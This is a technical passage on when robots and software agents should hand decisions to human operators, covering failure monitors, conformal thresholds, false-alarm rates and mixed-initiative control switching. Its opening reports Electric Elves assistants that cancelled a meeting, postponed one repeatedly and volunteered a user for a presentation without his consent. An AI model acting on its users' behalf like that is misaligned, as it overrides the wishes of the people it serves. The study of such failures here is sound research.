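- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after the time limit.

The time limit had returned the decision to a program that was not fit to make it. Scerri and colleagues replaced the limit with transfer-of-control strategies, sequences planned in advance. H(5)A means that the human has control of the decision for up to five minutes, and then the agent decides. D means an action that gains time but causes some disruption, such as postponing the meeting once by fifteen minutes. To compare strategies, they estimate how good each party's decision would be, how soon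 the human is likely to reply, how fast the harm from waiting grows, and how much disruption it takes to gain time.

Their method also works for the valve robot. If it asks, waits up to T seconds and then acts alone, its expected cost is

a + w × (average wait, cut off at T) + P(reply by T) × h × C + P(no reply by T) × f × C

With the original figures (replies averaging 20 seconds and a limit of 60 seconds), this comes to 12.6, slightly worse than the cost of 12 for waiting without a limit. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent should take the decision back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds what the human's better judgement is worth. It never reaches that point if waiting costs rise steadily and a reply is always equally likely in the next minute.

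In practice, the longer a robot waits without a reply, the more likely it is that the link is dead. If there is a 5% chance that the link is dead when the robot asks for help, that chance rises to about half after 60 seconds of silence and nearly 90% after 100 seconds. A time limit is then essential, and the strategy with a 60-second limit still has an expected loss of only 13.6, compared with 20 for acting alone. The valve robot's plan ended with the robot entering its fallback state instead of making its own decision, which is safer whenever the robot asked because it could not be trusted to act.

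Friday's best plan depended on the situation. In the researchers' model, when a user was in the office before a small meeting, acting alone was worth 14.8 points, asking and then deciding was worth 41.9, and waiting indefinitely was worth −277. When the user was away before a large meeting, asking first gained nothing, and postponing the meeting to buy time made things worse. Buying time helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely. A robot might buy time by lowering a heavy load to the floor before asking, which wastes effort if the operator always answers at once.

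Ten people used the improved system between June and December 2000, and their assistants handled nearly 700 meetings without repeating any of the four errors. Scerri and colleagues did not run the two versions side by side, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. They also assumed that the user's answers would always be correct, which sets h to zero. That may be reasonable when asking people whether they will attend their own meetings, but it would be unsafe when an operator is looking at a distant valve through a camera.

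### The reject option and learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have studied a simpler form of the problem for over fifty years. A program with a reject option may decline to give an answer when it is likely to be wrong. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in 1970, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a modern statement of it: reject when the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) expresses the threshold as a ratio:

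(cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

For the valve robot, rejecting means asking, which costs 12, and a correct action costs nothing. The ratio is 12/500, the same 2.4% as before.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to rejecting a case, but a human answers some cases better than others. Learning to defer accounts for this by training a model together with a rule for when to pass a case to a human. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if the only aim is to minimize mistakes, the best policy is to defer whenever the model is at least as likely as the expert to be wrong on that case. Training requires examples of the expert's decisions.

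Training a model together with the rule for when to defer to an expert can improve the model as well as the rule. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is always right about the larger group. A simple model trained alone has to fit both groups and does badly on each. Trained with the option to defer, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one properly.

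This specialisation has a drawback for a remote robot, because the policy will be weakest on the cases it normally defers and will have to handle them without help if the link fails. A designer who uses this method should test the policy without the operator and give it a fallback state for every kind of deferred case.

### When the estimates are wrong

The valve example assumes exact figures that nobody would have in practice. The table shows how much each figure can change, with the others held fixed, before the robot should act alone.

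| Estimate | Value in the example | Act alone if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the robot fails, f | 4% | below 2.4% |
| Chance that the operator errs, h | 1% | above 2.6% |
| Cost of failure, C | 500 | below about 233 |
| Operator's effort, a | 5 | above 13 |
| Waiting cost per second, w | 0.1 | above 0.5 |
| Wait, t | 20 s | above 100 s |

The margins for f and h are narrow. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 2.4%, the robot would need about 125 runs in a row without a failure. However, the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability lies on, a point that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes about Chow's rule. Mistakes close to the threshold also cause only small losses. If f is 3%, a robot that wrongly acts alone loses only 3 units on average. If it estimates f at 1% when the true value is 10%, it loses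 38.

Large errors of that kind are most likely in unfamiliar conditions. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data. A robot can estimate f for an ambiguous case from similar cases it has met before, but it has little evidence about a new kind of case. The next section covers how to estimate f and spot such cases. Even in familiar conditions, a single threshold may not be best. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes do better. A robot could similarly use separate thresholds for valves and doors.

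Rare disasters are harder to account for. Suppose that turning the wheel carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak costing a million units. That adds 100 to the expected cost of acting alone, five times the cost of all the ordinary failures. The operator might also cause a leak, so the decision now depends on the difference between the robot's and the operator's tiny probabilities of causing one. Confirming that a rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a leak, too many to carry out on a real valve.

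The operator may also fail on the same cases as the robot. An h of 1% averaged over all valves is a poor guide to how often the operator errs on the ones that confuse the robot. Suppose steam hides the wheel in many of these cases, so the operator, who sees the same picture, errs in half of the cases where the robot would fail and in 0.5% of the rest. The overall h is then about 2.5%, and asking costs 19.4, barely less than acting alone. Asking is most useful when the operator has information the robot lacks, such as a second camera or a plan of the building, or can make better use of what the robot sends. If the robot cannot interpret its force readings, it should at least include them in the request.

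### Cases that always go to a human

A designer can avoid some of these estimates by listing actions that the robot may never take alone, such as opening a sealed container or moving after a collision. The robot then doesn't need a value for f, so nobody has to estimate the exact cost of a leak. Someone still has to judge which failures are bad enough to justify putting an action on the list. The list doesn't reduce h, and the time test still applies.

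A list also sends the operator easy cases. If a listed valve operation has only a 0.5% chance of failure, acting alone costs 2.5 and asking costs 12. A hundred such requests waste 950 units, almost the cost of two broken valves. An operator who approves a hundred routine requests may also stop checking them, which raises h for a request that does need checking. Short lists of irreversible actions are therefore easier to justify than long ones, and the expected-cost rule can be used for all other actions.

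People are unlikely to think of every constraint an agent needs. Electric Elves let users forbid certain actions or insist on being asked. Scerri and colleagues had ten constraints after combining those from all users, more than any single user was able or willing to supply. These ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in Friday's model but still left Friday many choices.

Finally, the robot has to recognise when a listed case has arisen. Cruise's software misclassified the impact with the pedestrian as a side collision, so a rule to ask for help after hitting a person might not have stopped the car from pulling over. A rule covering any impact would have required the software only to detect the impact, but it would also have led to more requests about minor bumps.

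## Detecting that the robot's policy is failing

The rule for when to ask the operator depends on f, the robot's chance of failure if it carries on. Past runs give an average for f, but it can change within seconds once the gripper is on a wet wheel. A monitor tracks this change by repeatedly computing a score during the run, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Its designer must choose what the score measures and where to set the threshold.

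### What each signal measures

One possible score is the disagreement among several trained policies. Engineers train several copies, each on a different sample of the recordings, and compare the movements they propose. If five copies would turn the wrist by 10, 11, 10, 9 and 10 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they propose 10, −5, 22, 0 and 13 degrees, it is 91.6, which suggests that the recordings do not determine what to do here. Training several large models takes a lot of computation. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) instead makes small random changes to a single trained model and measures how far the altered versions diverge. With both methods, the copies can share a mistake. If all of them have learned to reach for a bottle's usual spot, they will still propose similar movements when the bottle is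 gone.

A novelty score measures how different the current scene is from those in earlier successful runs. To compute it, the monitor converts the camera image into a list of numbers and finds its distance from the nearest cluster of lists from those runs. However, *VLA-Scope* (2026) points out that a policy may succeed in changed conditions, and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) adds that some failures involve nothing visibly unusual. For example, a freshly painted valve wheel would raise the score without being any harder to turn, while a slip on a familiar wheel might not raise it.

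Engineers can also train a second network to predict the risk of failure directly, using runs labelled as successes or failures. This network can recognise a familiar situation that often ends in failure, but it needs recorded failures to learn from, and its estimates are unreliable in scenes unlike the recordings.

When successive plans disagree, it is a sign of erratic behaviour. A policy that plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again has two plans for the next eight. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares the two and adds up the differences over the run. It compares batches of sampled plans, because two single plans can differ by chance. The total soon becomes high if a robot wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, but it would stay low for the valve robot, whose wrist turns steadily.

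Agia and colleagues detect a steady failure like that one by giving a vision-language model the images so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asking whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something. The two monitors together detected over 97% of the failures in the team's tests, 18% more than either did alone. A model that judges progress from video will still miss damage the cameras cannot show, such as a cracked valve stem.

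Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Some policies choose each movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses words. A monitor can measure such a policy's uncertainty by the entropy of the movements' probabilities. If four movements have probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is 0.24 bits, and if each has 25%, it is 2 bits. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses such uncertainty measures to decide when a robot should ask for help. Many newer policies generate continuous movements and give no probabilities, so the monitor has to sample several plans and measure their spread. Low entropy shows only that the model strongly favours one movement, which may be the wrong one. High entropy can be harmless, for example when two spokes of a wheel are equally good to grip.

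### ThriftyDAgger: a budget for human time

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines two of these signals, novelty and risk, and sets their thresholds according to how often a human is willing to help. It measures novelty by the disagreement among several policies, and risk as 1 − Q, where Q is a learned estimate of the chance of reaching the goal, with later success counting for less. The robot asks for help if either score is above its threshold. The risk score matters mainly in familiar places with little room for error, such as when a ring has to go over a peg.

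The supervisor specifies a budget for requests, such as 1% of time steps. The program then sets the novelty threshold so that only the top 1% of scores from all the states the robot has visited exceed it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. Because each signal has its own 1% budget, the total can reach nearly 2% of steps. In the main experiment, novelty triggered switches on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

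In that experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it onto a peg. The robot learned first from 30 human demonstrations and then from the help it received. The table shows the results after this training. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods in which the robot asks for help when it predicts a large difference between its own movement and the one a human would make.

| Method | Success without help | Success with help | Requests per successful run |
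|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 4.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.7 |
| Human watches and decides | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.2 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.4 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.4 |

Removing the novelty signal lowered the success rate with help the most, presumably because the robot then seldom asked for help. But each method also trained its own policy, so the table does not isolate the quality of the detector. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger and constant human monitoring each succeeded in all 15 runs with help.

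Hoque and colleagues also had ten people each supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 insertions per session, compared with 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger, and participants found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21 and 18. When participants watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 insertions, even though participants had no card game to play.

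A budget is a weak safeguard because it reflects the supervisor's availability rather than the danger. With a threshold at the top 1% of past scores, even a robot with a flawless policy would request help about 1% of the time. In an unfamiliar building, far more than 1% of states may score above the old threshold, in which case the budget no longer limits the number of requests.

### A threshold from successful runs

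Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold according to a tolerated rate of false alarms. It needs only a set of successful runs, called calibration runs, and the highest score that the monitor gave during each. Suppose nine successful practice runs on the valve had these highest scores:

0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.45, 0.62

With N runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

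k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a tolerated rate of 20%, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.45. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds this threshold.

The method works because a tenth successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. Its highest score exceeds 0.45 only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2 in 10. A stricter target needs more runs. For a 5% rate, nine runs give k = 10, but there are only nine scores, so the designer needs at least 19 runs.

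This guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs but does not ensure that the monitor detects any failures. Even a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it. The 20% is also an average over all possible sets of nine calibration runs. With one particular set, there is a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 43%. Most importantly, the guarantee applies only when new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. If the practice valve was clean and dry and the real one is rusty and surrounded by steam, the real runs may score above 0.62 almost every time.

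*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which uses this approach with a threshold that varies during a run. The threshold varies because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may indicate a problem while the arm moves through open space. FAIL-Detect's most consistent score comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise of a known size, so that unusual observations produce noise that is too large. This score took about 0.04 seconds per step to compute. The plan-comparison method from Agia and colleagues took 1.45 seconds with 256 sampled plans, and in simulation it usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended.

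Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill with two arms. In simulation, they ran their main policy 1,000 to 2,000 times in each condition. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would give 50%. Using the best score for each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy a designer could expect, because a designer has to choose one score in advance.

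In simulation, thresholds set under normal conditions still worked after the researchers raised a camera by 10 centimetres mid-run. They worked much less well on the real robots when the towel started out crumpled or was a new colour. With some scores, the monitor flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. Successful runs in these conditions were often slow and jerky, so an operator might have wanted to know about some of them anyway. Recalibrating on 17 to 20 successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a team at a damaged reactor may not be able to collect that many before the robot has to work.

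### KnowNo: asking when more than one plan is left

Conformal prediction can also help a robot recognise an unclear instruction. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, in which a language model plans the robot's next step by answering a multiple-choice question. The model writes four possible steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

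Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both remain as options and the robot asks which to use. The threshold comes from 400 example situations for which people have marked the right answer. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, and the rest of the method is the same as for the valve. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn and not just on average.

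In simulated tests with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than four other ways of deciding when to ask. The tests on real robots show how much asking a target can require:

| | Sorting toy food: KnowNo | Sorting toy food: no help | Kitchen tasks: KnowNo | Kitchen tasks: no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | – | 85% | – |
| Right plan | 76% | 41% | 87% | 62% |
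| Task completed | 74% | 38% | 76% | 51% |
| Runs with a question | 92% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for choosing the right plan, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it assumes that the text given to the model correctly describes the objects present and that the person always answers correctly. *LBAP* (2024), a later method, adds an estimate of whether each proposed step is feasible.

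When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which handled the multiple-choice format badly, KnowNo still reached the target for plans, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. A weak planner therefore means more work for the operator. KnowNo would be useful to the valve robot if the instruction was "close the valve" and the room had two valves, but it would not detect the gripper slipping.

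### Which signals hold up in changed conditions

Lee and Har tested five signals on a vision-language-action model after changing the objects' positions or appearance, or the surroundings. They used 6,000 simulated runs in 12 sets, and chose all their thresholds from successful runs in the original conditions. They also tested a real arm that had trained on a green cup and had to pick up a black one. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

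| Signal | Average in simulation | Worst and best set | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: distance from familiar scenes | 0.63 | 0.36–0.95 | 0.82 |
| Novelty: error of a network trained on familiar scenes | 0.74 | 0.54–0.97 | 0.95 |
| Entropy of sampled plans | 0.84 | 0.43–0.95 | 0.72 |
| Spread of sampled movements | 0.81 | 0.48–0.95 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement among altered models | 0.87 | 0.64–0.96 | 0.86 |

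Disagreement was the most consistent signal across the sets. Novelty was excellent in some sets and worse than guessing in others, yet one of the novelty scores was the best signal on the real arm. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure may be more closely linked when a robot has only one task. With only 50 runs on the real arm, the ranking of the other signals there could easily change. All five signals did poorly when the simulated objects in one set moved to new positions, and even disagreement reached only 0.64.

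Learned predictors of risk also lose much of their accuracy on tasks that need new skills. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small network on a policy's internal values, using only the part of each failed run before things went wrong. They counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the failure, and averaged the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20%. In simulation, their monitor scored 68% on familiar tasks and 39% on tasks that needed a skill absent from its training. On a real robot, it fell from 48% to 26%. A method based on distance from earlier failures and successes scored 71% on the familiar simulated tasks but only 16% on those that needed new skills.

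Podolinsky and colleagues set a target for detecting failures in time as well as one for false alarms. In 4 to 7 of their 14 simulated set-ups, depending on the target, their procedure could not show that any threshold met both, so it returned none, which is useful to know before the robot enters the building. When the procedure did return a threshold, it always met the false-alarm target on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met that target in 40–86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for ordinary conformal thresholds.

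Including changed conditions in the calibration runs helps. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with clutter, extra objects and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration of a risk monitor. On a real arm, the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. But both policies failed so often that flagging every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so the improved monitor scored higher than that only with the second policy.

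*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robot manipulation, describes uncertainty-triggered intervention as immature, and these results support that. For a hazardous site, measuring disagreement among models and separately checking progress looks like the best starting point. The designer should calibrate the detector on runs with dim light, steam, worn parts and a dirty lens, then test it on a kind of disturbance left out of the calibration.

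Even a correct alarm may come too late for a human to prevent the failure. In *LM-X* (2026), alarms based on a sudden rise in uncertainty came on average 0.93 seconds before the failure with one version of a policy and 1.54 seconds before it with a better-trained version, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. One or two seconds is far too short for a human to take over but long enough to stop a slow arm, so the monitor should be able to stop the arm without waiting for the operator.

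### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 attempts and would fail in 100 of them. Its monitor detects 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the successful attempts. That gives 90 true alarms and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones. Of the 585 alarms, only about 15% are real. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula. If π is the share of attempts that fail, then

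share of alarms that are real = π × detection rate / [π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

The result depends heavily on how good the policy is. With the same monitor:

| Attempts that fail | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A monitor can therefore score well on a benchmark where the policy fails half the time and become a nuisance when it supervises a reliable policy. A 5% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. A monitor with 76% balanced accuracy might detect 76% of failures and raise false alarms in 24% of successful runs. At a 1% failure rate, only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

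Responding to alarms can be worthwhile even when only 15% of them are real. The valve robot's chance of failure is 1% overall, 15% when there is an alarm, and about 0.1% when there isn't. Using the figures from the earlier example, carrying on after an alarm loses 77 units on average, while asking the operator for help loses 12, provided the alarm comes early enough for the operator to help.

For the operator, though, more than five in six alarms are false. Operators naturally respond by answering more slowly or dismissing alarms after a glance. If they dismiss half of the alarms unread, only 45 of the 100 failures get any attention, which in effect cuts the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 45%. The experiments on these monitors provide little evidence of how quickly operators start ignoring alarms. Participants in the study by Hoque and colleagues reported more frustration with SafeDAgger,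 which interrupted them 22 times per session, than with ThriftyDAgger, which interrupted them eight times. But they had instructions to answer every request, so the study could not show whether people stop responding.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real at a 1% failure rate. Raising the threshold that far would also miss more failures. Alternatively, the first alarm could stop the arm and start a slower check, such as a vision-language model reviewing the video, before anyone calls the operator. If the check confirms 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, the operator receives 81 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 62% are real. However, nine more failures would be missed, and the arm would pause briefly at each of the 585 alarms. These figures hold only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently, which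 they will not do if both rely on the same steamed-up camera. A second check that uses force or joint readings would be less likely to fail at the same time.

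## Choosing who may start a handover

An alarm from the monitor does not by itself change who controls the robot. In the valve example, the robot could only stop and send a request, and the operator decided whether to take over. A designer could instead let the program pass control to the operator, or take it away, without waiting for anyone to agree. That leaves three possible arrangements:

| Who may switch | What the operator has to do | How it fails |
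|---|---|---|
| Only the human | Notice when a switch is needed, in both directions | The operator switches late, or not at all if busy, ill or cut off |
| Only the robot | Be ready to drive whenever control arrives | The program misjudges the situation and the operator cannot correct it |
| Either (mixed initiative) | Choose when to switch, accept the robot's switches and keep track of who has control | Human and robot keep reversing each other's switches |

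Much of the experimental evidence comes from a group at the University of Birmingham, working with wheeled robots indoors. Their operators can drive the robot with a joystick or joypad, or they can click a point on a map and let the robot drive itself there. The group calls the second mode autonomy, although the human still sets the destinations.

### When only the human can switch

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, tested whether people make good use of a button that switches between the two modes. Of the 24 participants, 23 produced usable data. After training, each person took a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back three times, once with only the joystick, once with only autonomy and once with the button. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made autonomous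 driving worse. In another part, the operator had to look at ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional objects, and say whether they were identical or mirror images. The researchers told participants to prioritise the cards over the driving.

| | Joystick only | Autonomy only | Human switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 430 s | 484 s | 414 s |
| Collisions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Time for one set of cards | 41.7 s | 39.5 s | 39.3 s |
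| Workload score (lower is better) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

The button saved only 16 seconds compared with the joystick, but it cut collisions by about three-quarters. Most of the joystick collisions happened while people were driving and doing the cards at the same time. Deciding when to switch was more work than leaving the robot in autonomy, and participants called it "more stressful and demanding", though also "more fun". The cards took 33 seconds with no robot to look after, so even a robot that was driving itself took up some of the operator's attention.

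The experiment made switching fairly easy. Participants had practised with both disturbances beforehand, and a set of cards appearing on the desk is an obvious cue to let the robot drive. Outside the laboratory, the operator may not realise that anything has changed. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, a theoretical paper, shows how much then depends on attention. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) uses matrices, but with single numbers the condition for a human to take over without the robot's agreement begins at

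D ≥ H / p

D is the extra loss expected from leaving the robot in control, H is the loss from the act of taking over, and p is the probability that the human will step in. If H is 2, an alert operator with a p of 0.8 takes over once D reaches 2.5, while a tired operator with a p of 0.2 waits until D reaches 10.

Operators' experience also affects when they intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnel systems. The study, at Australia's national research agency CSIRO, let each person intervene once per tunnel system by giving the robot a new waypoint. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced operators, who waited until the robot was closer to failing. In simulations of what the robot would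 have done next, it explored most after help from experienced operators. Help from novices made no significant difference compared with no help. In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better without any help.

Experienced operators knew that the robot often frees itself, so they gave it time. Waiting was a good habit in this experiment because a stuck robot lost only time. If a gripper were slowly losing hold of a container, the novices' habit of intervening sooner would be safer. The result is less certain than it looks, because there were only five experienced operators and the analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as four different people. Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 operators who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, intermediates 4.2 and experienced operators 6.8.

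Most participants preferred a robot that asks for help to one that leaves them to notice the problem. The preference seemed stronger among novices, but the difference between groups was not significant. Since a help request leaves the decision with the human, a designer can let only the operator switch control without making them watch the robot constantly, provided the robot's warning signals are good enough.

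### How EMICS decides to switch

A request achieves nothing if nobody reads it. The Birmingham group's next system, the expert-guided mixed-initiative control switcher (EMICS), can therefore switch control by itself in either direction. Its "expert" is a route planner that works from a map of the building, without sensor noise or unexpected obstacles, and calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination. If s_E is that speed and s_R is the robot's actual speed, the error at time t is

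e_t = s_E − s_R

EMICS then smooths the error, so that a brief slowdown hardly counts and a long one adds up:

E_t = 0.06 × e_t + 0.94 × E_{t−1}

If the operator looks away and the robot stands still, the error is 0.1 metres a second, the maximum EMICS allows for, and the smoothed error rises from zero to 0.07 after 20 updates. The first version switched control at 0.07. Chiou and colleagues had chosen both this threshold and the smoothing by replaying the 2016 runs and finding the values that best matched the moments when people pressed the button. In a pilot test, however, this version switched too often to be practical.

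The second version uses fuzzy logic, in which an error can be partly "medium" and partly "large". It switches when the error is large, unless the robot is reversing, because a driver who reverses is probably getting the robot out of a tight spot. With the published settings, "large" outweighs "medium" once the error exceeds about 0.074 metres a second, so the new rule works much like a slightly higher threshold with an exception for reversing.

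Neither version predicts whether the robot or the operator would do better. Like TEAR, EMICS switches control to the other side on the assumption that it can fix the problem. If the robot gets stuck while the operator is busy with the cards, EMICS gives control to the operator, who isn't looking at the robot.

To test EMICS, the researchers brought 16 participants from the 2016 study back to the same simulated maze. Each did one run in which only the program could switch and one in which either the program or the operator could. The table compares these runs with the same people's earlier runs with the button.

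| | Only the human (7 months earlier) | Only the program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 419 s | 392 s | 374 s |
| Collisions | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Time for one set of cards | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Workload score | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

The differences in collisions are not significant. The other improvements over human-only switching are significant, but participants had already practised both the maze and the cards before the EMICS runs. When either side could switch, EMICS made on average only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and it made none for four participants. Practice therefore probably explains much of the 44 seconds saved.

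The comparison between the two EMICS runs is fairer, because the researchers varied their order. Mixed initiative was 18 seconds faster than program-only switching but felt like more work. The program made three switches where people made a dozen, which suggests that many human switches are unnecessary. In *Human initiative variable autonomy*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues had already found that operators switch in response to the situation and to poor performance, but also return to whichever mode they prefer.

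*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared robot-started and human-started switching in a simulated office, where operators also had a second task. Robot-started switching made the work more efficient and less demanding but reduced situation awareness, while human-started switching did the reverse. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "do something meaningful". Such confidence lowers workload, but it may also leave the operator unprepared when control comes back. The operators rated their own awareness, and people can be wrong about what they have missed. Still, the result makes sense, because an operator who chooses to take over has usually looked at the scene first, while one who receives control without warning has to do so when already responsible for the robot.

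### Conflicts for control

EMICS did less well with a real robot. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, used it to search a corridor and two offices of a university building for stuffed animals, with a meerkat representing a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. They also had to identify hazard signs. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had weak WiFi. After searching each area, the operator had to mark the victim, the hazard and the robot's path on a paper floor plan. This time everyone tried all three conditions, in varying order, so practice did not favour any of them.

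| | Joypad only | Only the human switches | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366 s | 328 s | 350 s |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total time on the floor plan | 60 s | 54 s | 55 s |
| Errors on the floor plan | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Human-started switching was significantly faster than driving by hand. Mixed initiative fell between the two in speed, but the study was too small to distinguish it from either. Collisions and floor-plan results did not differ significantly.

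Problems arose when operators did something the route planner had not allowed for. Some drove up to a hazard sign to read it, and others edged slowly past the box. EMICS measured poor progress towards the destination and gave control to the robot, and the operators immediately took it back. Chiou and colleagues call this a conflict for control, and the switch counts fit their explanation. EMICS made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches. Operators made the other 11.7, which was 2.6 more than when they alone could switch. This increase is about what we would expect if they reversed three-quarters of EMICS's switches. Runs with more EMICS switches also took longer, although EMICS may have switched control more often for people who were already struggling.

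EMICS waits a couple of seconds after each switch before it can switch again. A pause like this can stop the rapid switching that a badly set threshold causes, but reading a sign takes longer than two seconds. A longer pause would only postpone the conflict, because the operator and the program would still be heading for different places.

The group's later system, HierEMICS, tackles that mismatch directly. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes how it adds two inputs to the measure of progress: the operator's state, meaning whether they are attending to the robot, and the operator's intent, meaning where they are trying to drive it. A hierarchy of rules then decides whether to switch. The two inputs separate cases that look identical to EMICS:

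- The operator is attentive and steering towards a hazard sign. Slow progress towards the old destination is not a failure, so the operator should keep control.
- The operator has turned away to fill in the floor plan and the robot is standing still. The robot should drive.
- The robot is stuck and the operator is looking elsewhere. Giving the operator control would achieve nothing until they look back.

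In the researchers' comparison, HierEMICS led to fewer conflicts for control and fewer collisions than EMICS. An estimate of the operator's intent can still be wrong, though. This is most likely when the operator has spotted something that is not on the map, which is also when taking control away would do the most harm.

*Flip Co-op* (2025) uses game theory instead of hand-written rules for takeovers. It looks for an equilibrium, a pair of switching strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. This could prevent pointless reversals if the robot and operator have the same goal. It would not have helped with the hazard sign unless the program had first registered that the operator's destination had changed.

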